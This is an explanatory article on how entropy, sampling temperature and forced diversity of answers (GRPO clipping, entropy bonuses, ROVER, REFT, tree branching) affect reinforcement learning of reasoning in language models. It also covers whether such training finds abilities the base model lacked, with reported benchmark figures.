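*ENVS* also states that this kind of training cannot raise entropy again without an explicit entropy bonus. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, raised it by changing one limit in GRPO. The method normally stops increasing a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the answers. This favours tokens that are already probable, because a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with 0.01 can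 rise only to 0.012. With the limit raised to 28%, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing.

Cui and colleagues instead restrained the updates of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 52.2 on average with the better of their two methods, compared with 45.8 with plain GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only 2.0 points.

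### Entropy is a poor guide to performance

The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted does not establish that lower entropy causes better performance. In an ordinary training run, entropy falls while accuracy rises, so a smooth curve can relate the two even if neither causes the other. The curve also applies only when nothing keeps entropy from falling.

To keep entropy from falling during training, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus when they trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The bonus switched on only when entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended above that of the model trained without the bonus. The model could therefore improve without losing its randomness.

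They also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and performance during training. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance always rose as entropy fell, as the curve implies for average accuracy. The second column of figures is for the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with success in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
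| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only the programming benchmark comes close to the predicted −1, although the model had trained only on mathematics. On all five mathematics tests, higher entropy went with more success in 64 tries, which is plausible because varied answers are less likely to repeat the same mistake. Jin and colleagues concluded only that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. These figures come from one model, whereas Cui and colleagues tested 11.

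Lowering entropy is not enough to improve a model either. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each answer with a probability of one half, whether it was right or wrong. This sometimes improved Llama and QwQ models, as well as the Qwen mathematics models in which others had first reported the effect. The limit on probability increases also made the models more deterministic, but Chen and colleagues found that the fall in entropy did not by itself explain the gains.

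Keeping entropy high does not guarantee progress, because a model can keep choosing different words without trying better solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in such training, describes runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated without a trend. In another run, which restrained high-covariance tokens as Cui and colleagues recommend, early gains were followed by a collapse in answer length.

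### Raising and lowering the temperature

Developers control the randomness of sampling mainly through the softmax temperature. If a model choosing between two tokens picks one of them 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks that token about 2.5% of the time at 0.6.

Wang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 while training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but led to less accurate code. The researchers suggest that higher temperatures help because there are so many possible programs and the model tries only eight per problem. But a high temperature can make entropy grow out of control. They chose 1.0 for their final training. The whole programming stage raised the model's score on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems from 67.4% to 71.5%, but this gain does not measure the benefit of the temperature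 alone.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied a different kind of temperature in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, ROVER, is based on each token's value, defined as the probability of reaching a right answer if all later tokens are picked uniformly at random. This value is zero only if no right answer can follow, so an agent that always takes the token with the highest value will reach a right answer whenever one exists.

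The proof relies on three features of the task: every choice has a certain result, different choices never lead back to the same text, and answers are either right or wrong. It establishes that a deterministic policy can be optimal once the values are known. It does not provide the values, and a model could never try all possible continuations. ROVER therefore estimates them from answers that the model samples, and represents them through changes in the model's own probabilities:

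$$Q(s,a) = \rho\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\bigr].$$

The temperature $\rho$ determines how strongly a value changes the policy. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, a value of 0.5 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.6 at $\rho = 1$ and about 1.1 at $\rho = 4$. At $\rho = 0.01$ the factor is $e^{50}$, which makes the choice practically deterministic.

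He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 updates at each of these settings. At 0.01, the model did better on a single try but was less likely to find a right answer when given many tries. At 4, entropy stayed constant and the model performed worse. They used 1 in their other experiments as a compromise. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the tests of evolution strategies, a setting of 0.001 made training severely unstable.

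These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, although a more deterministic setting helped single-try accuracy in one study and hurt it in the other. Wang and colleagues changed how the model sampled its practice answers, while He and colleagues changed how strongly the model responded to them and, by default, sampled them at a temperature of 0.6. Neither study tried practice without sampling, so the comparisons indicate how much randomness suited a particular method, but not whether learning needs it.

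### Forcing answers to differ

A higher temperature adds randomness to every token, including those in the middle of a calculation, where a mistake ruins the answer. A designer can instead force the answers to differ at a chosen point. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, chose the first token, which in a mathematical answer is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To".

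Models give some first words far higher probability than others, even though the choice hardly affects whether the answer is right. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first word an average probability of 0.65 and its twentieth most likely 0.000013. When Kim and No forced the model to start with each word in turn, it answered 87.7% of the problems correctly with the most likely word and 85.4% with the twentieth. The less likely words also led to answers that differed beyond the first word. Ordinary sampling would use the twentieth word about once in 77,000 answers. Even at a temperature of 2, a group of eight answers would include it only 1.4% of the time.

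The training method REFT draws four tokens at random from the 20 most likely first tokens and starts an equal share of the group's answers with each. In a group of eight, two answers start with each token. The model samples the rest of each answer as usual, and GRPO compares the results.

Kim and No tested several ways of adding variety, using the 3-billion-parameter version of the model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems for which at least one answer was right.

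| Training method | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| GRPO with ordinary sampling | 84.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| REFT | 86.3 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Branching where the model is uncertain (LATR) | 84.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| A different temperature for each answer | 85.1 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| A higher temperature for uncertain tokens | 85.7 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| A temperature of 2 for the first token only | 85.6 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

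REFT did best at every number of tries and took about as long as ordinary sampling to produce its answers. The three earlier methods, branching and the two that vary the temperature over whole answers, took 1.3 to 4.8 times as long. The differences in accuracy are small, however. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and the single-try advantage over GRPO is one problem for LATR and 23 for REFT.

The gains were larger on harder problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average single-try score on four tests rose from 37.6% with GRPO to 43.8% with REFT. Two of those tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either adds almost a point to the average. Kim and No report that the gains in their main comparisons persisted over three training runs.

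The improvement seems to come from better coverage, meaning a wider range of whole answers. Merely stopping GRPO from reinforcing the first token did not improve its results. Forcing different tokens at the model's most uncertain point among the first 64 tokens helped less than forcing them at the start.

REFT guarantees four different openings, but it chooses them by chance and samples everything after them. A designer could remove both sources of chance by using the eight most likely openings and continuing each one greedily. The eight answers would still differ, so GRPO could compare them. However, their frequencies would not match the model's probabilities, so the update would not estimate the ordinary policy gradient. REFT already departs from that gradient at the first token, and Kim and No deliberately leave this uncorrected because a correction would restore the preference for common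 openings.

Tree methods branch at several points in an answer. If the model tries two tokens at each of three points, it produces eight answers. It cannot branch at every token, because even 30 branching points would give over a billion answers. Yang and colleagues describe three methods, TreeRL, TreePO and BFS-PO, that branch mostly where the model is most uncertain. TreePO reuses its work on the shared beginnings of answers, which reduces the computation needed to generate them by up to 43%. BFS-PO starts new branches from the shortest correct answer found so far, so that the model learns to reason more briefly.

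A program can calculate where the model is uncertain and list the most likely tokens there without random sampling. Continuing each one greedily would then make the whole tree deterministic, although these methods normally sample within it. Yang and colleagues warn that many branches may differ only in wording and follow the same reasoning, which would also be a problem for a deterministic tree.

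### Does training find anything the base model could not?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning with sampled answers only sharpens a model, meaning it raises the probability of solutions the model could already find. If so, sampling selects among existing abilities and contributes little to discovery. Researchers test this by comparing the trained model with its base model when each gets many tries.

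Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the harder one.

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, and He and colleagues found it again. A model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell behind its base model after only four tries on AIME 2025 and after 32 on HMMT 2025, another competition. ProRLv2, trained from a small DeepSeek model, shows a milder version of the pattern. On AIME 2024, its success rate with a single try was 52.6%, compared with 29.3% for the original model, but with 64 tries it was 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for the original. The experiments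 with random rewards also suggest that training draws on abilities the model already has, since such rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

This loss does not always occur. ROVER outperformed its base model at every number of tries up to 256. At 256, its average on three competition tests was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. REFT also improved success over 64 tries. Even ordinary GRPO did so in Kim and No's experiments, where the three models gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points on average on the four harder tests. However, those models had already had further training before the experiment, and 64 tries may be too few to reveal a loss that would appear at 256.

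Doing better over many tries does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. He et al. compared 32 answers from each model to one competition problem and found two strategies in ROVER's answers that did not appear in those from the base model or a model trained with GRPO. But if the base model uses a strategy in 1% of its answers, there is a 72% chance that a sample of 32 will not include it.

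Whether a model "could already" solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. Ordinary softmax sampling gives every finite answer some positive probability, so a base model could in principle produce any solution given enough tries. But if the answer has a probability of one in a million, a group of eight samples will almost never include it. If training on easier problems raises that probability to 1%, some groups will include the answer and GRPO can reinforce it. Training can thus extend what a model solves in practice.
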